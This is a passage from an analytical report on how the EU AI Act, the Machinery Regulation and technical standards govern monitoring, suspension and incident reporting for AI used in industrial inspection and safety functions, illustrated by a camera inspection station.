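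If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale.

The word "authority" addresses a weakness seen at Yokkaichi, where operators who could switch off the AI phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to present an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, the route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The record is the most persuasive item because the other four can be written down without ever being put into practice.

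The duty on input data covers the most ordinary failure at the inspection station. If the Act applied there, a plant that controls the lamp and the lens could hardly call images taken through a dusty lens representative. The duty to monitor is vaguer. The appliedAI Institute's *Operational Monitoring* lists processor load, uptime, error rates, response times and throughput as measurements that help deployers meet it. At the station, none of these measurements changed while the lamp aged and more defects escaped. A deployer who followed all of the institute's advice would do better, because the institute also covers monitoring of the model, as a separate practice. But a deployer could present the infrastructure figures alone and call them monitoring.

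Six months of logs would cover the eight weeks in which the lamp aged, but would be too short for the slow changes that Gao and colleagues found in five years of chemical batches, or for a customer who reports a broken part after two years. A plant that wants to compare today's model with the one it commissioned should keep the commissioning data for as long as it uses the model.

The suspension that Article 26 requires is hard to carry out. If the station's operator needs 30 seconds per part, inspecting all 20,000 parts a day by hand takes about 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Unless the plant has planned for a slower belt and kept its inspectors in practice, its managers have a strong incentive to conclude that there is no risk. Article 26 does not require the plant to rehearse a suspension.

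### The provider's monitoring

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use them to judge whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the analysis must include interaction with other AI systems. This would cover two learned controllers that keep correcting each other, but not interaction with an ordinary controller whose threshold an engineer has changed.

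To meet its monitoring duty under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, a provider must be able to measure performance, and statistical theory shows that it cannot do so from inputs and scores alone. It also needs correct answers, most of which the deployer holds as complaints, recheck results and seeded tests. Article 72 allows deployers to supply such data, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". A contract should be more specific. For example, it could require the plant to send the results of 170 seeded defects every quarter and the provider to reply within a set time.

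The Act has stricter rules on information from suppliers. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI models or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt. Such an agreement could give a provider the access that some of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees lacked, but Article 25 gives no such right to a plant that buys the finished machine.

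### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one in which the AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as the provider has established a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline depends on the harm.

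Suppose the relief-valve component fails on 1 March and the plant notices at once. The plant must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If a worker is seriously injured, the provider must report by 16 March. The deadline is 11 March if someone dies, and 3 March if the failure seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Until the provider has informed the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. Engineers should therefore save the model version and the sensor data before they try a fix.

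The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability among the aims of serious incident reports. The Act required this guidance by August 2025, and the Commission published the draft for comment that September, along with a reporting template.

The reports should serve accountability well because they record the date and responsible company for each case. They are less suited to early warning because they cover harm only after it has happened. Like accident investigations, they omit near misses and the hours of operation needed to calculate a failure rate.

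### Safety functions in machinery

The Omnibus moved the EU Machinery Regulation to the part of the Act's list where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through supplementary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European policy on workplace safety, calls this a sector-specific approach. The change is meant to spare machine makers two overlapping sets of rules.

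The new requirements have to reflect the Act's rules on logging, human oversight, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, but not Article 26, which covers the user's duties to monitor a system, suspend it and keep its logs. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds those who make and sell machines, so a plant that uses a learned safety function may never acquire these duties. Workplace-safety law obliges employers to inspect and maintain equipment, but it was not written for models whose performance declines without a visible fault. This gap matters because many of the changes that degrade a model, such as a dirty lens or a new material, happen in the plant, where the maker cannot see them.

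The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for machine learning, which apply from January 2027. An outside body must assess any safety component, or system embedded in a machine, that ensures a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions. These data must remain available for one year, and a log of safety-software versions must remain available for five.

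The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in service, or any behaviour that came from training. The difference matters because most industrial models are frozen before delivery. These models do not evolve, but they can still fail as their surroundings change, as the replayed chemical records showed. Under either reading, a frozen model that detects people near a machine may need outside assessment, because makers of such devices may certify them without an outside body only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which EU law accepts as evidence of compliance.

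### Technical guidance

Laws leave most of the engineering to standards and guidance. Functional safety covers control systems that people's safety depends on, and its main document on AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional-safety standards, Class II requires additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A large vision network would probably not fall into Class I.

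The report also describes designs in which a conventional function supervises the AI, restricts its output or takes over from it. These designs follow the same logic as Simplex, so they work best where an ordinary sensor can measure the danger.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this advice into requirements, with further parts for guidance and worked examples. ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025, so a supplier that claims to follow it should name the part and the edition.

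In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and opened a consultation on a first formal proposal in November 2025. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain, monitor whether inputs stay inside it, record data for continuous safety assessment, and design for the people who use the system. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA applies the operational design domain, an idea from the car industry, to any AI-based system.

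In the runway experiment, a monitor of this kind barely lowered the error rate among accepted images, so an applicant should not present it as a detector of wrong answers. The Omnibus also requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's design requirements into account. Unlike the passage on machinery, these amendments do not mention post-market monitoring or incident reporting.

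In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published voluntary guidance on operational technology. The guidance is more concrete than the AI Act about fallback because it includes thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It also warns, as Bainbridge did, that staff who rely on automation may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Its advice to keep a human in the loop has the same weakness as Article 14 when time is short.

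### The inspection station under these rules

The AI Act imposes almost no duties when the station is used as a quality check. The supplier and the plant must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to work with AI, but the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Everything else about monitoring depends on the customer's contract, the law on defective products and the plant's own judgment.

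The maker might also add a second learned model to the same camera to detect a hand near the reject gate and stop the gate before it can crush a finger. This model would perform a safety function of the machine. The table is based on the wide reading of "self-evolving".

| Task | Quality check | Hand detection |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | The maker assesses the machine | An outside body assesses the safety function |
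| Records | The Act requires none | The machine records safety decisions (one year) and software versions (five years) |
| Monitoring by the maker | As the contract provides | Required once the new AI requirements apply, by August 2028 |
| Monitoring by the plant | As the customer and the plant decide | The maker's instructions and workplace-safety law |
| Reports | To the customer, about defective parts | The maker informs the market surveillance authority of risks and, under the new requirements, of serious incidents; the plant reports accidents under national law |

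The quality check and the hand detector may share a lens, so the same dust can weaken both. The plant would have to answer to an authority for the hand detector and only to its customers for the quality check, but it would be sensible to test both together. At the start of each shift, staff could put a part with a known crack on the belt and a dummy hand near the gate.

If the plant's own engineers retrain the hand detector in a way the maker did not foresee, and the change creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, the plant may legally become the manufacturer and take on the maker's duties. A light curtain, which stops the gate when a hand interrupts a beam, would avoid most of these difficulties. It is simple enough to verify and does not rely on a camera that dust can obscure.

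### Why the law sets no measures

None of these laws specifies how many errors a monitor must catch or how soon it must detect a decline. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. The legislators reasoned that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. Article 72 likewise requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks.

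There are good technical reasons for this restraint. A single measure for relief valves, cranes and hiring software would almost certainly be wrong for most of them. Overall accuracy, for example, would be a poor measure for the inspection station, and a fixed limit on drift would suit some plants much worse than others.

One objection to the duty to monitor is that an authority can hardly verify it without a defined measure. One plant might record only uptime, while another might insert 170 known defects each quarter to test its system. Both could truthfully say that they monitor their AI, but only the second would be likely to notice if its miss rate doubled. Article 15 of the Act partly meets this objection by requiring providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Deployers must base their monitoring on those instructions,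 so they at least receive a baseline. But nothing obliges anyone to repeat those measurements at set intervals.

The Commission could close much of this gap in its 2027 guidance by using the template to ask each provider for the harmful change it most needs to detect, the size of change that matters, the expected delay before an alarm, the rate of false alarms, and the person who must act on an alarm. It would not have to choose a measure for every industry. For the station's seeded test, the entry might be a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, with an 81% chance of detection and a 4.7% chance of a false alarm per test. An authority could check that claim with its own set of cracked parts.
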